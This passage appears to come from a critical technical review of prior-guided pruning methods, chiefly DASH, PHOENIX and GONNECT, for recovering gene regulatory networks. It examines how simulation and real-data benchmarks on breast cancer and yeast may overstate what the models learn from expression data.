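As with magnitude pruning, a deletion is weak evidence about the biology. If two pathways contain mostly the same genes, the network may need only one of them to predict drug response, even if both affect the response.

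### Penalties that depend on the prior

Instead of forbidding unlisted links, a method can make them more costly. Statisticians did this in sparse regression before it appeared in neural networks. To predict a gene's activity y from the activities x₁, x₂, … of its possible regulators, they choose the coefficients β₁, β₂, … that minimise

½ Σ (y − Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ)² + κ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|

The first sum measures the prediction error over the samples. The second part penalizes each regulator according to the size of its coefficient. κ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and wⱼ is the penalty factor for regulator j, which is low if the prior lists its link and high if it doesn't. If every wⱼ is 1, this is the standard lasso method.

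If the regulators are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, we can find each coefficient without the penalty and then move it closer to zero by κwⱼ, or set it to zero if its size is no more than κwⱼ.

We can treat the weights in the three-regulator example as these unpenalised coefficients. Let κ be 0.3, with a penalty factor of 0.5 for listed links and 2 for unlisted ones. A listed link then needs a coefficient above 0.15 to survive, and an unlisted link needs one above 0.6:

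| Link | Unpenalised coefficient | Listed? | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→X | 0.9 | yes | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 2→X | 0.1 | yes | 0.15 | deleted |
| 3→X | 0.5 | no | 0.6 | deleted |
| 1→Y | 0.2 | no | 0.6 | deleted |
| 2→Y | 0.7 | no | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3→Y | 0.6 | yes | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Because the measurements outweighed the prior, pruning removed the link 2→X, which the prior listed, and kept 2→Y, which it did not list. The prior still affected the result, since 3→X was removed but would have been kept if the prior had listed it.

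DASH also allows both corrections, but it differs in how it treats links that the data don't support. In the regression, a low penalty makes it easier for a listed link to survive, but with uncorrelated regulators, a link whose unpenalised coefficient is zero stays at zero whatever its penalty factor. In DASH, such a link can survive if λ is high enough.

### Soft links in GONNECT

Lieftinck applied such a penalty to GONNECT, an autoencoder, which is a neural network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. GONNECT compresses the activity of 1,000 genes into 109 numbers, each of which corresponds to a broad biological process in the Gene Ontology. Lieftinck trained it on 9,797 tumour samples from 32 types of cancer.

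The first version uses a hard mask. The second keeps the listed connections as "fixed links" and adds the unlisted ones as "soft links", which carry a penalty:

loss = reconstruction error + (α/m) Σ |w|

The sum covers only the m soft links, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The network is an ordinary fully connected one when α = 0, and the penalty acts as a hard mask when α is infinitely large. The penalty matches the one in the regression formula with a penalty factor of 0 for listed links and 1 for unlisted links.

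Lieftinck chose α = 1,000 to get good reconstructions with few active soft links. The network has roughly 3.5 million soft links, so each unit of weight adds only about 0.0003 to the loss. After training, 174 soft links (0.005%) had weights larger than 0.01, Lieftinck's threshold for calling a link active. These were enough for the network to perform as well as a fully connected one.

The count of 174 depends on the threshold. Lieftinck used ordinary gradient-based training, without a proximal step that sets weights to exactly zero. About 96% of the soft links had weights below 0.001, but they were not deleted. The fixed links carry no penalty, so GONNECT cannot remove one that is wrong. ParsVNN is the reverse, since it can remove listed links but not add new ones.

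One of the active soft links restored a known relationship between tissue development and the regulation of a process in which cells lose their attachments and become mobile. The Gene Ontology includes this relationship, but Lieftinck had lost it when simplifying the ontology to fit the network. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Lieftinck doesn't report how many other lost relationships came back.

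Other soft links are harder to interpret. The ten strongest links from genes to processes all involved the same process, the breakdown of faulty proteins, for which the ontology listed only one of the 1,000 genes. Some of the newly linked genes plausibly take part in it, since they help cells respond to misfolded proteins. Others have roles in cholesterol transport or insulin sensitivity. Lieftinck found that soft links tended to concentrate on units that started with few connections, and suggested that this may be a general behaviour of such networks rather than a reflection of biology. Training can use a unit with few listed inputs to carry whatever information reduces the error, and the unit's name may then no longer describe what it computes.

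Two other models can also learn links that are not listed in the prior knowledge. Deep GONet, which classifies samples by their gene activity, penalises connections outside the Gene Ontology rather than forbidding them. ExpiMap, which Lieftinck cites as a predecessor, can add genes to known groups of genes that act together.

### The loss term in PHOENIX

The penalties in GONNECT apply to individual connections. PHOENIX's prior term, which the first section mentioned, applies to the network's predictions instead. The loss has two parts:

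loss = τ · (error against the measurements) + (1 − τ) · (disagreement with a prior model)

The prior model is a simple formula that calculates how fast each gene's activity changes by adding up the activities of its listed regulators and subtracting the gene's own activity. If gene X has an activity of 0.5 and its two listed regulators have activities of 0.6 and 0.3, the prior model gives a rate of change of 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. A regulator known to lower the gene's activity counts as negative. If the direction of a regulator's effect is unknown, the model counts it as positive, which PHOENIX's developers found good enough.

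During training, the computer compares PHOENIX's rates of change with those of the prior model. In the original version, Hossain and colleagues made this comparison on simulated gene activities, so the prior could also guide the network in states that were not measured. They chose the weight of the prior term by testing predictions on validation data, and for yeast they set it to 0.05 (τ = 0.95). A higher τ gives the prior less weight, the reverse of DASH's λ, and at τ = 1 only the measurements count.

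PHOENIX can depart from the prior model when the measurements support a different answer. In simulations, Hossain and colleagues left some true links out of the prior, and PHOENIX still learned parts of the true network missing from the prior.

PHOENIX's loss term also affects the strengths of the links, whereas DASH leaves those strengths to training. The prior model gives every listed regulator the same strength and assumes that effects are linear. A heavily weighted prior term therefore pulls PHOENIX towards these crude strengths as well as towards the listed links.

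### Why the loss term leaves the network dense

PHOENIX stays dense even with the prior term. Hossain and colleagues report that the term raised sparsity only from 7.5% to 9.9% in a simulation with 350 genes, from 0.10% to 0.17% in yeast, and from 0.03% to 0.11% in breast cancer.

One reason is that the term depends only on the network's predictions, and a dense network can make the same predictions as a sparse one. Suppose an unlisted regulator affects a gene through two hidden units, with a strength of +0.3 through one and −0.3 through the other. The two effects cancel, so the network's predictions match the prior that this regulator has no influence, but all four connections remain. In the 350-gene model, the additive branch alone has 40 paths from each regulator to each gene, so effects can cancel in many ways.

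The shape of the penalty also affects how close weights get to zero. PHOENIX's prior term is a squared error, whose pull weakens as the error shrinks. If the prior model implies that a weight should be zero, the pull on a weight of 0.01 is a hundredth of the pull on a weight of 1, so even slight noise in the measurements can keep the weight away from zero. The absolute-value penalties in sparse regression and GONNECT pull equally hard whatever the weight's size. This is why the regression can produce exact zeros, and why most of GONNECT's soft links end up so close to zero.

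### Training with the prior, then pruning

A dense network trained with the prior term can still be pruned afterwards. Hossain and colleagues tested this as an alternative to DASH and called it PINN+MP. PINN stands for "physics-informed neural network", the type of model that inspired the loss term, and MP for magnitude pruning.

The procedure trains PHOENIX to completion with the prior term. It then deletes the lowest-ranked p% of the weights in each of the four weight tables, trains the remaining weights further and measures the validation error. Hossain and colleagues tried nine values of p between 50% and 99%, and repeated the whole procedure three times. They chose the sparsest network whose average error was within one standard error of the lowest, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

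In PINN+MP, the prior can affect pruning only by changing the connections' weights during training, so the link from regulator 2 to gene X would survive only if the prior term had made its weights large enough. DASH uses the prior directly when it ranks the connections, so the link could survive even if its weights had stayed small.

PINN+MP does have an advantage in timing. It deletes nothing until training is complete, so an unlisted link has time to develop a large weight, whereas DASH makes its biggest cut after only 3 or 10 epochs. But PINN+MP doesn't fix the arbitrary scale of the weights in the additive branch. Rescaling those weights doesn't change the predictions, and the loss depends only on the predictions, so the prior term is the same at every scale.

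In the simulations, PINN+MP recovered the true network less accurately than DASH on average (see the next section), and it took longer. For the 350-gene simulation with 5% noise, it needed 1,721 epochs, compared with 192 for DASH, and Hossain and colleagues call it impractical for this reason. However, this comparison seems biased toward DASH, because the figure for PINN+MP includes the search for the best sparsity, while the figure for DASH appears to cover a single run with λ already chosen. At 192 epochs each, the 25 runs in the earlier example of choosing λ would take 4,800 epochs. PINN+MP also has a setting to tune, τ, so a fair comparison would count both searches in full.

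### The methods compared

| Method | Can it delete a listed link? | Can it keep an unlisted link? | What makes the network sparse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask (knowledge-primed networks, GenNet, P-NET) | No, but training can shrink its weight | No | The database |
| ParsVNN | Yes | No | The database, then sparsity penalties |
| Sparse regression with prior-based penalties | Yes | Yes, if the evidence outweighs the higher penalty | The penalties |
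| GONNECT with soft links | No, but training can shrink its weight | Yes, if it reduces the error enough | The penalty on unlisted links, plus a threshold |
| PHOENIX with the prior loss term | No, but training can shrink its weight | Yes | Nothing; it stays dense |
| PINN+MP | Yes, if its weights are small | Yes, if its weights are large | One cut after training |
| DASH | Yes, if λ is low enough or the schedule keeps fewer links than the prior lists | Yes, if λ is low enough or the schedule keeps more links than the prior lists | Repeated cuts during training |

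## Does it recover the true connections when the truth is known?

Nobody has a complete list of which genes affect which in a living cell. In a simulation, researchers can write that list first, generate gene activity from it, and then count how many links a pruned network gets right. Hossain and colleagues used simulations to test DASH against the unpruned PHOENIX model and ten other methods. DASH recovered the network most accurately in all four settings, but they had given it a prior that contained at least 90% of the true links.

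### The simulated data

For the simulations in the PHOENIX paper, Hossain and colleagues started with a published map of gene regulation in yeast, with 690 genes and 1,094 links. From it they took a smaller network of 350 genes and 590 links, in which only about one in 200 of the possible links exists. They gave the links random strengths and turned each network into a system of differential equations.

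They then drew 160 random sets of starting activities and ran the equations from each one, which gave 160 trajectories per gene. Each trajectory had values at times 0, 2, 3, 7 and 9, which cover most of the change before the system settles. They used only five time points because real time courses are short. They used 140 trajectories for training, 10 for validation and the last 10 for the final test. In the DASH experiments, they added random noise of about 0, 5 or 10% of the average activity to imitate measurement error.

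Hossain and colleagues made the prior by copying the true network and moving some of its links to randomly chosen pairs of genes. The share of moved links always matched the noise level, so at 0% noise the prior was the true network. At 5% noise, the prior for 350 genes had about 560 of the 590 true links and about 30 false ones.

### What the score rewards

After training, Hossain and colleagues multiplied the weight tables to get the gene-to-gene network and counted every nonzero entry as a link. They scored the result by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true links found and the share of absent links correctly left out.

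A dense network scores about 50% under this rule. It finds every true link but also links almost every other pair of genes. Even a fairly sparse network can have this problem, because a link can pass through any of PHOENIX's 80 hidden units (40 in each branch). If we deleted 82% of the connections at random, about 93% of gene pairs would still have a path between them. If we deleted 96%, about 12% would.

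A high score also doesn't mean that most of the recovered links are real, because absent links outnumber true ones by about 200 to 1. DASH scored 90.7% with 350 genes and 5% noise. If it found 90.7% of the true links and left out 90.7% of the absent ones, its network would contain about 535 true links and 11,300 false ones. Hossain and colleagues report only the average of these two percentages, so the actual counts could be quite different. They acknowledge that DASH's network seems to have more links than the true one, and suggest that correlations between genes may be why.

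### The competing methods

Seven of the methods use no prior:

- L0 puts a random gate on each weight and penalises open gates, which pushes weights to exactly zero.
- C-NODE penalises the number of inputs that influence each output.
- PathReg uses gates like those in L0 and penalises the probability of an open path from an input to an output.
- DST (dynamic sparse training) learns which weights to mask at the same time as it learns the weights.
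- IMP is iterative magnitude pruning, with the surviving weights reset to their starting values.
- SynFlow scores each connection by how much of the total flow from inputs to outputs passes through it, without using any data.
- SparseFlow is iterative magnitude pruning without the reset. Liebenwein and colleagues designed it to study how pruning affects a model's ability to generalise, and they didn't test whether it finds true links.

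The other three methods are PHOENIX with the prior loss term, PINN+MP (which prunes that model after training), and prior-only pruning. All three use the same prior as DASH.

### Results for 350 genes

These are the results at 5% noise, in order of balanced accuracy. The prediction error is the mean squared error on the test trajectories.

| Method | Uses the prior? | Sparsity | Balanced accuracy | Prediction error (×10⁻³) | Epochs |
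|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | Yes | 94.6% | 90.7 ± 0.4% | 2.4 ± 1.2 | 192 |
| Prior-only pruning | Yes | 83.5% | 87.3 ± 0.8% | 2.6 ± 0.9 | 79 |
| PINN+MP | Yes | 87.0% | 82.4 ± 0.2% | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 1,721 |
| DST | No | 92.8% | 71.9 ± 0.5% | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 244 |
| SparseFlow | No | 96.0% | 70.9 ± 1.5% | 3.6 ± 0.6 | 220 |
| PathReg | No | 56.5% | 61.9 ± 1.0% | 8.0 ± 1.8 | 200 |
| IMP | No | 81.9% | 61.7 ± 0.7% | 4.7 ± 1.1 | 308 |
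| PHOENIX with the prior loss term | Yes | 9.9% | 58.6 ± 0.7% | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 160 |
| SynFlow | No | 79.3% | 58.4 ± 0.6% | 7.0 ± 2.1 | 271 |
| C-NODE | No | 6.2% | 55.9 ± 0.1% | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 214 |
| L0 | No | 33.8% | 55.0 ± 0.5% | 8.5 ± 1.0 | 134 |
| PHOENIX, unpruned | No | 7.5% | 51.8 ± 0.03% | 3.0 ± 0.4 | 67 |

DASH deleted about 95% of the connections without predicting noticeably worse than the unpruned model. Its prediction error is too close to those of prior-only pruning and PINN+MP to rank the three.

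Sparsity alone doesn't explain the differences in balanced accuracy. IMP and prior-only pruning left similar numbers of connections, but prior-only pruning scored about 26 points higher. SparseFlow produced the sparsest network, yet scored about 20 points below DASH.

The first version of the DASH paper, by Hossain and colleagues, did not include DST or SparseFlow, the strongest methods without a prior, in its comparison. Without them, DASH's lead over the best method without a prior would be about 29 points instead of 19. The table also has no row for DASH with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged, which would be the cleanest way to measure what the prior adds. IMP and SparseFlow are both close to that setting, but they differ by 9 points.

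### More noise and more genes

The next table gives the balanced accuracy of the main methods in all four settings. The last row is our calculation of what the prior itself would score as the recovered network.

| Method | 350 genes, 0% noise | 350 genes, 5% noise | 350 genes, 10% noise | 690 genes, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 91.1 ± 1.2 | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 85.4 ± 4.2 | 91.4 ± 0.2 |
| Prior-only pruning | 88.0 ± 0.5 | 87.3 ± 0.8 | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 87.7 ± 1.7 |
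| PINN+MP | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 82.4 ± 0.2 | 83.8 ± 0.7 | 75.9 ± 0.2 |
| DST | 72.3 ± 1.2 | 71.9 ± 0.5 | 67.2 ± 2.6 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| SparseFlow | 72.8 ± 0.7 | 70.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 3.0 | 69.9 ± 1.5 |
| IMP | 63.2 ± 1.7 | 61.7 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 2.1 | 58.3 ± 2.1 |
| PHOENIX, unpruned | 54.8 ± 0.6 | 51.8 ± 0.03 | 50.1 ± 0.3 | 50.6 ± 0.1 |
| The prior itself | 100 | about 97.5 | about 95 | about 97.5 |

DASH did as well with 690 genes as with 350. Its network was 93.9% sparse, compared with 80.8% for prior-only pruning. Its prediction error was 4.3 (×10⁻³), about the same as the unpruned model's 4.4. Prior-only pruning had an error of 5.9 ± 2.4, and PINN+MP had the lowest, at 3.7.

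At 10% noise, DASH's lead over prior-only pruning shrank to 0.2 points, far less than the variation in DASH's own results. DASH still kept fewer than half as many connections (9.2% of the original weights, against 20.3%), but it no longer predicted as well as the unpruned model. Its error was 5.8 ± 1.3, compared with 3.5 for unpruned PHOENIX and 4.1 for both DST and PINN+MP.

These results don't fit well with the claim that DASH makes models more robust to noise. Between 0 and 10% noise, DASH lost 5.7 points of balanced accuracy and prior-only pruning lost 2.8. Hossain and colleagues base the claim partly on plots of estimated link strengths, where prior-only pruning and PINN+MP produce more spurious effects as noise rises, while DASH keeps the overall structure. Because the data and the prior get worse together in these experiments, we can't tell which caused the losses. Hossain and colleagues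 also moved 20% and 40% of the prior's links while keeping the data noise-free, a test covered in a later section.

PINN+MP is a useful comparison because it uses the same prior as DASH at a different stage. It was within 2 points of DASH at 0 and 10% noise, but 8 points behind at 5% noise and more than 15 points behind with 690 genes. It also took far more training.

### Does the gain depend on PHOENIX?

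PHOENIX has biology built into its activation functions and its two branches, so DASH might work only because of that design. To check, Hossain and colleagues replaced PHOENIX with an ordinary two-layer network with about as many weights and a standard activation function, ELU. They used the data for 350 genes with 5% noise.

| Method | Sparsity | Balanced accuracy | Prediction error (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
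| No pruning | 0% | 50.0% | 5.2 |
| L0 | 29.6% | 51.2% | 8.1 |
| C-NODE | 48.8% | 50.3% | 5.3 |
| PathReg | 47.1% | 55.3% | 8.2 |
| DASH | 89.4% | 88.4% | 3.8 |

On a plain network, DASH's balanced accuracy was only 2.3 points lower than with PHOENIX, so most of the gain doesn't depend on PHOENIX's design. Pruning also improved the plain network's predictions, but they were still worse than those of PHOENIX with DASH.

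This test did not include prior-only pruning, PINN+MP, DST or SparseFlow. The three methods compared with DASH all lacked the prior and kept more than half of the connections. The test therefore shows that DASH can impose the prior on a plain network, but it does not show that the learned weights improve on the prior there.

### How much did the prior give away?

The prior alone scores higher than DASH in every setting. At 5% noise, it includes about 95% of the true links and excludes more than 99.9% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 97.5%. A method that ignored the measurements and returned the prior unchanged would beat DASH by almost 7 points and DST by more than 25.

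DASH started with nearly all of the links, while DST, SparseFlow and IMP had to find them from the measurements alone. Its lead over them therefore doesn't show that it learns more from the data, and the roughly 70% that DST and SparseFlow reached is respectable for methods without a prior. The prior was a better list of which links exist than the network DASH produced from it, but it can't replace the trained model because it doesn't contain the strengths of the links.

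Pruning may not have been necessary to recover the list. Hossain and colleagues scored the unpruned PHOENIX model by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true link gets a larger estimated strength than a randomly chosen absent one. With a similar prior that also recorded whether each link raises or lowers activity, the model reached an AUC between 0.96 and 0.99. In the DASH experiments, the unpruned model with the prior loss term had a balanced accuracy of only 58.6%.

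Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring rule. AUC depends on how the links rank by strength, whereas the DASH experiments counted every non-zero link as present, however weak. For a given AUC, some cut-off on the link strengths must give a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − √((1 − AUC)/2). That is about 86% for an AUC of 0.96 and about 93% for 0.99, which is similar to DASH's results. Finding the best cut-off would require knowing the true network, so a cut-off chosen in practice would do somewhat worse. Applying a cut-off would also simplify only the list of links, whereas DASH makes the model itself smaller.

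The comparison with prior-only pruning is more informative because both methods used the same prior. DASH scored 3 to 4 points higher in three of the four settings, and in all four it kept only a third to a half as many connections. So using the learned weights helped, at least under this pruning schedule.

But the help probably didn't come mainly from correcting the prior. DASH led by 3.1 points at 0% noise, when the prior had no mistakes to correct. At 5% noise, the prior omitted about 5% of the true links, so recovering all of them would add at most 2.5 points, less than DASH's 3.4-point lead. At 10% noise, when the prior had the most mistakes, the lead almost disappeared, though the noisier data also made the mistakes harder to correct.

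A likelier explanation is that DASH removed more of the unwanted paths that arise when links share hidden units. Even with a perfect prior, prior-only pruning scored 88.0%, so turning the prior into scores for individual connections must have lost some information. DASH also trained for longer (about 190 epochs, against 80 for prior-only pruning at 5% noise), and some of its higher score may come from the extra rounds of pruning rather than from a better choice of connections. Comparing the two methods at equal sparsity would help settle this.

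The most direct test of whether DASH learns from the data would be to check how it handled the links that Hossain and colleagues moved in the prior. For 350 genes at 5% noise, the prior was missing about 30 true links and had 30 false ones in their place. The DASH paper doesn't report how many of the missing links DASH recovered or how many of the false ones it deleted.

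## On real data, how much of the agreement comes from the data?

Hossain and colleagues also tested DASH on gene activity from breast cancer patients, yeast and human bone marrow, though bone marrow has no reference network to compare against. In breast cancer, DASH matched the reference network no better than prior-only pruning did, so the measurements seem to have contributed almost nothing to the choice of links. In yeast, DASH was 9 points ahead of prior-only pruning, which is the paper's best evidence that the data contribute. But the yeast prior and the yeast reference come partly from the same experiments, and on a different reference the lead fell to 2 points.

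### The three datasets

| | Breast cancer | Yeast | Bone marrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 11,165 | 3,551 | 529 |
| Samples | 186 patients, one sample each | 24 time points, measured twice | Single cells in five batches |
| Time | Pseudotime | Real time, every 5 minutes | Pseudotime |
| Reference network | Binding of 62 transcription factors in a breast cancer cell line | Binding data, and a separate network from switching factors on | None |

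Pseudotime treats samples as successive moments of one process, so the breast cancer model is trained on samples from 186 people as if they all came from one patient. Hossain and colleagues note in the PHOENIX paper that there is no established way to order whole-tissue samples like these.

The breast cancer reference comes from ChIP-seq, which uses an antibody to pull a transcription factor out of cells with the DNA attached to it, then sequences that DNA to find where the factor was bound. The yeast binding data come from ChIP-chip, an older version that identifies the DNA with a microarray. Binding is only indirect evidence of regulation. *Integrated Assessment and Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding* points out that a factor can bind near a gene without any relevant effect on it. The breast cancer reference also describes MCF7 cells, a laboratory-grown line, rather than the patients'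 own tumours.

In all three studies, the prior matrix P is a motif map, and the co-regulation matrix C records which proteins physically interact.

### Breast cancer

Hossain and colleagues trained on 170 patients, chose λ using 8 others, and tested on another 8, who were consecutive in the ordering.

| Method | Uses the prior? | Sparsity | Balanced accuracy | Prediction error (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
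| DASH | Yes | 92.71% | 95.69% | 7.76 |
| Prior-only pruning | Yes | 93.44% | 95.67% | 7.80 |
| PINN+MP | Yes | 92.00% | 54.02% | 7.79 |
| DST | No | 67.02% | 50.42% | 7.78 |
| IMP | No | 36.02% | 50.34% | 7.77 |
| PathReg | No | 14.09% | 50.24% | 7.92 |
| L0 | No | 10.77% | 50.15% | 7.90 |
| C-NODE | No | 11.20% | 50.01% | 8.06 |
| PHOENIX, unpruned | No | 0.03% | 49.99% | 7.78 |
| PHOENIX with the prior loss term | Yes | 0.11% | 49.99% | 7.82 |
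| SparseFlow | No | 95.70% | 49.70% | 7.76 |
| SynFlow | No | 91.93% | 49.37% | 7.78 |

DASH leads prior-only pruning by 0.02 points. Hossain and colleagues don't report the spread across runs on the real data, but in the simulations DASH's balanced accuracy varied by 0.2 to 4.2 points. The two methods are therefore tied. Prior-only pruning ignores the learned weights when it chooses connections, so this comparison provides no evidence that the patients' data improved the choice. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that DASH "primarily builds on the prior knowledge" here.

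The selected blending weights, 0.995 for the first layer and 0.95 for the second, are consistent with this. They are weaker evidence than the tie, because λ is not a percentage and was chosen using data from only eight patients.

The prediction errors also show how little we can learn about the links from these data. All twelve methods have errors between 7.76 × 10⁻⁵ and 8.06 × 10⁻⁵, a range of about 4%. Gene activity was scaled from 0 to 1, so an error of 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ means that a typical prediction was off by about 0.009. In the PHOENIX paper, Hossain and colleagues found that such predictions look so good because most of the genes barely change along the ordering, so a flat line predicts them well. The fit was less impressive when they looked only at the most variable genes.

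DASH and SparseFlow have the same prediction error on the test patients, 7.76, but DASH scores 95.69% on the links and SparseFlow scores 49.70%. The two networks are very different, yet prediction error alone gives no reason to prefer the one that matches the binding data.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the methods without a prior recover relations no better than chance, but as in the simulations, any nonzero path counts as a link, so the denser networks almost inevitably score about 50%. If we deleted 90% of the breast cancer model's connections at random, more than 99% of gene pairs would still have a path through one of its 600 hidden units. PHOENIX with the prior loss term, for example, scores 49.99% in the table, but when Hossain and colleagues ranked the links of such models by strength, the AUC against MCF7 binding data was between 0.90 and 0.96.

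PINN+MP scored only 54.02%, although it had the same motif map and almost the same sparsity as DASH. A high score therefore required using the prior directly in the pruning score, not just giving it to the model during training.

### Yeast

The yeast data come from cells that researchers had synchronised to divide in step. The measurements cover two hours, or about two rounds of cell division. Hossain and colleagues trained on one replicate and tested on the other.

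This test is easy in one respect, because the replicates are "dye-swap technical replicates", meaning researchers measured the same material again with the fluorescent labels exchanged. In an earlier version of the PHOENIX paper, Hossain and colleagues declined to split the data this way because the replicates were so alike that the result would be "artificially good performance". They later adopted the split anyway. PHOENIX explained less of the variation in the later version (69%, down from 84%), so the change didn't obviously inflate the result, though other details of the analysis had also changed. The test still doesn't show how well the model would predict a new population of cells.

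| Method | Sparsity | Balanced accuracy, binding | Balanced accuracy, perturbation | Prediction error (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 97.18% | 88.43% | 66.79% | 5.27 |
| Prior-only pruning | 94.69% | 79.23% | 64.50% | 5.94 |
| PINN+MP | 95.01% | 55.39% | 52.95% | 6.09 |
| SparseFlow | 95.22% | 49.89% | 51.58% | 5.38 |
| DST | 77.80% | 49.92% | 50.33% | 5.18 |
| C-NODE | 10.89% | 50.04% | 50.17% | 4.87 |
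| PHOENIX with the prior loss term | 0.17% | 49.93% | 50.01% | 5.77 |
| PathReg | 12.09% | 50.11% | 49.92% | 5.35 |
| PHOENIX, unpruned | 0.10% | 49.87% | 49.92% | 4.84 |
| SynFlow | 85.65% | 49.57% | 49.77% | 5.41 |
| L0 | 34.43% | 48.43% | 49.28% | 5.33 |
| IMP | 83.22% | 49.99% | 48.45% | 5.46 |

On the binding data, DASH beat prior-only pruning by 9.2 points and had 11% lower prediction error. Both methods had the same prior, so the difference must come from using the learned weights. Hossain and colleagues present this as the case where DASH's blend of the prior and the learned weights helps, with λ at 0.75 in both layers. DASH predicted somewhat less accurately than the unpruned model, whose error was 8% lower.

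The learned weights could have helped identify which of the prior's links are wrong and which real links it lacks, but they could also have kept the model accurate enough for pruning to continue longer. The second effect seems to have been large, because the sparsities match a schedule in which DASH made twelve cuts after the first and prior-only pruning made six. As in the simulations, extra cuts can raise the score by removing more unwanted paths.

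On the breast cancer data, the same arithmetic gives three later cuts for DASH and four for prior-only pruning, and the two methods tied. DASH's 9-point gain came on the other dataset, where it pruned for much longer. Two datasets can't establish a pattern, but we would need to compare the methods at equal sparsity before crediting the gain to better-chosen links.

The second reference comes from a different kind of experiment, in which Hackett and colleagues (2020) switched on yeast transcription factors, followed the activity of other genes over time and fitted dynamical models to the results. Against this network, DASH scored 66.8% and prior-only pruning 64.5%. Both are well above the methods without a prior, so the motif map contains information about which genes respond to which factors. But DASH's lead is now only 2.3 points, which could be variation between runs.

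We would expect some drop with any method, because a factor can bind without having any effect, and switching it on can indirectly affect genes it doesn't bind. But the network is supposed to describe regulation, so if the learned weights had mainly corrected mistakes about regulation, we might expect more of the lead to remain here.

### Where the yeast prior came from

Hossain and colleagues cite Harbison and colleagues (2004) for both the motif map used as the prior and the binding data used as the reference. The prior is supposed to be outside knowledge and the reference an independent check on the result, so it matters how the map was made.

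Harbison and colleagues first ran ChIP-chip binding experiments on 203 yeast proteins to record which stretches of DNA each one bound. They then ran six motif discovery programs on those stretches to find DNA patterns that occurred there unusually often, as *An improved map of conserved regulatory sites for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes. After filtering, they had high-confidence patterns for 65 proteins. *PhyloGibbs* reports that when the programs found nothing for a protein, they took a pattern from earlier literature if they could, and that 102 proteins had a pattern in the end.

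The last step was to look for these patterns near genes. Harbison and colleagues kept a site in their published map only if it lay in a stretch that the same protein had bound and if at least three yeast species shared it.

The prior and the reference are therefore not independent. For many factors, the pattern came from the same binding data that later served as the reference. A pattern chosen because it is common in the stretches a factor bound will turn up in many of those stretches.

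How much this inflates the scores depends on which version of the map went into the prior. If it was the published map, every site in the prior would lie in a stretch that the same factor had bound, and the prior would be close to a partial copy of the reference. Glass, Huttenhower and colleagues (2013), in *Passing Messages between Biological Networks to Refine Predicted Interactions*, recognized this problem when they used the two datasets together, so they chose a version that lists every occurrence of a pattern, whether or not the factor bound there and whether or not other species share it. This removes the direct copying, but the patterns still come partly from the binding data. A short pattern can't encode hundreds of bound stretches, so the remaining overlap is probably modest.

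The PHOENIX paper by Hossain and colleagues cites the data files of Glass and colleagues for the motif map, which suggests that the PHOENIX paper used the unfiltered version, but neither it nor the DASH paper confirms this.

The prior and the reference share an origin, which raises the scores of both prior-only pruning and DASH, so it doesn't explain DASH's lead by itself. It could still contribute if DASH's extra cuts removed paths that the prior doesn't list, because those cuts would bring the network closer to the prior and therefore to the reference. This would also fit DASH's much smaller lead on the perturbation network, which comes from other experiments.

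### What the score counts

Binding experiments only cover transcription factors, so every link in the reference starts from one. A method without a prior has no information about which genes encode these factors, so it has to treat all 3,551 yeast genes as possible regulators. Much of the prior-informed methods' score may therefore come just from the prior showing which genes are regulators.

We can estimate how much that knowledge can raise the score. *Inferring transcription factor collaborations in gene regulatory networks* reports that the yeast binding data contain 6,253 links between 169 factors and 2,864 target genes at the threshold Hossain and colleagues used. A crude network that linked each of the 169 factors to all 3,551 genes would include every true link. If the score counts all 12.6 million gene pairs, this network would also leave out about 95% of the absent links, because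 most genes aren't transcription factors and so have no outgoing links. Its balanced accuracy would be about 98%, almost ten points higher than DASH's, even though it contains no information about which factor regulates which gene.

In the breast cancer data, linking every transcription factor to every gene would also give a high balanced accuracy, about 93% even if all of the roughly 1,600 human transcription factors were among the 11,165 genes.

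If the score counts only the pairs that the experiments covered, these crude networks would get 50%, because they wrongly include every absent link. The DASH paper doesn't state which pairs count, but Hossain and colleagues write that they compared the zeros and non-zeros of the extracted network with those of the reference, which suggests that all pairs count.

The results also support this. Glass and colleagues did restrict the score to covered pairs, and their yeast motif map had an AUC of 0.687. For a plain list of links, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so this is about 69%. It would be surprising if a motif map for humans, whose genome is far larger, led to 96% under the same restriction.

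Deleting 92.71% of the connections in DASH's breast cancer network at random would leave a path between about 96% of gene pairs. But if the balanced accuracy of 95.69% counts all pairs, the network must leave out at least 91% of the absent links. The surviving connections must therefore be concentrated in a small part of the network, as they would be if pruning had cut off most of the genes that aren't transcription factors.

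The prior-informed networks correctly reflect that most genes don't regulate other genes, which makes them better than models without this constraint. But biologists know that most genes aren't regulators before the experiment starts, and they can't tell from that which regulator to block.

### Does the trained model beat its own prior?

A direct way to measure how much the data contributes is to score the raw motif map against the same reference and see whether the trained network scores higher. In the simulations, the prior itself scored higher than DASH. The DASH paper doesn't report this comparison for real data.

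The PHOENIX paper does make this comparison for the unpruned model with the prior loss term. Hossain and colleagues report that this model matched the binding data better than the prior did in both yeast and breast cancer, and conclude that it used the expression data to improve on the prior. The main text gives the model's AUCs (0.93 for yeast), but the figure for the prior is in a supplement.

Even a large gap in AUC would not prove that the expression data were responsible. A motif map is a list of yes-or-no links and can't rank the pairs it omits, whereas a trained model gives every pair a strength. Suppose that a map contains 40% of the true links and 1% of the pairs with no link, and that the AUC is calculated over all gene pairs. The map's AUC is (0.40 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.70. Suppose also that 3% of the pairs with no link start from a transcription factor. Ranking the listed links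 first, the unlisted pairs that start from a factor second, and everything else last raises the AUC to about 0.99. This ranking uses only the map, which already shows which genes are factors. A model trained towards the map could easily learn the same ranking.

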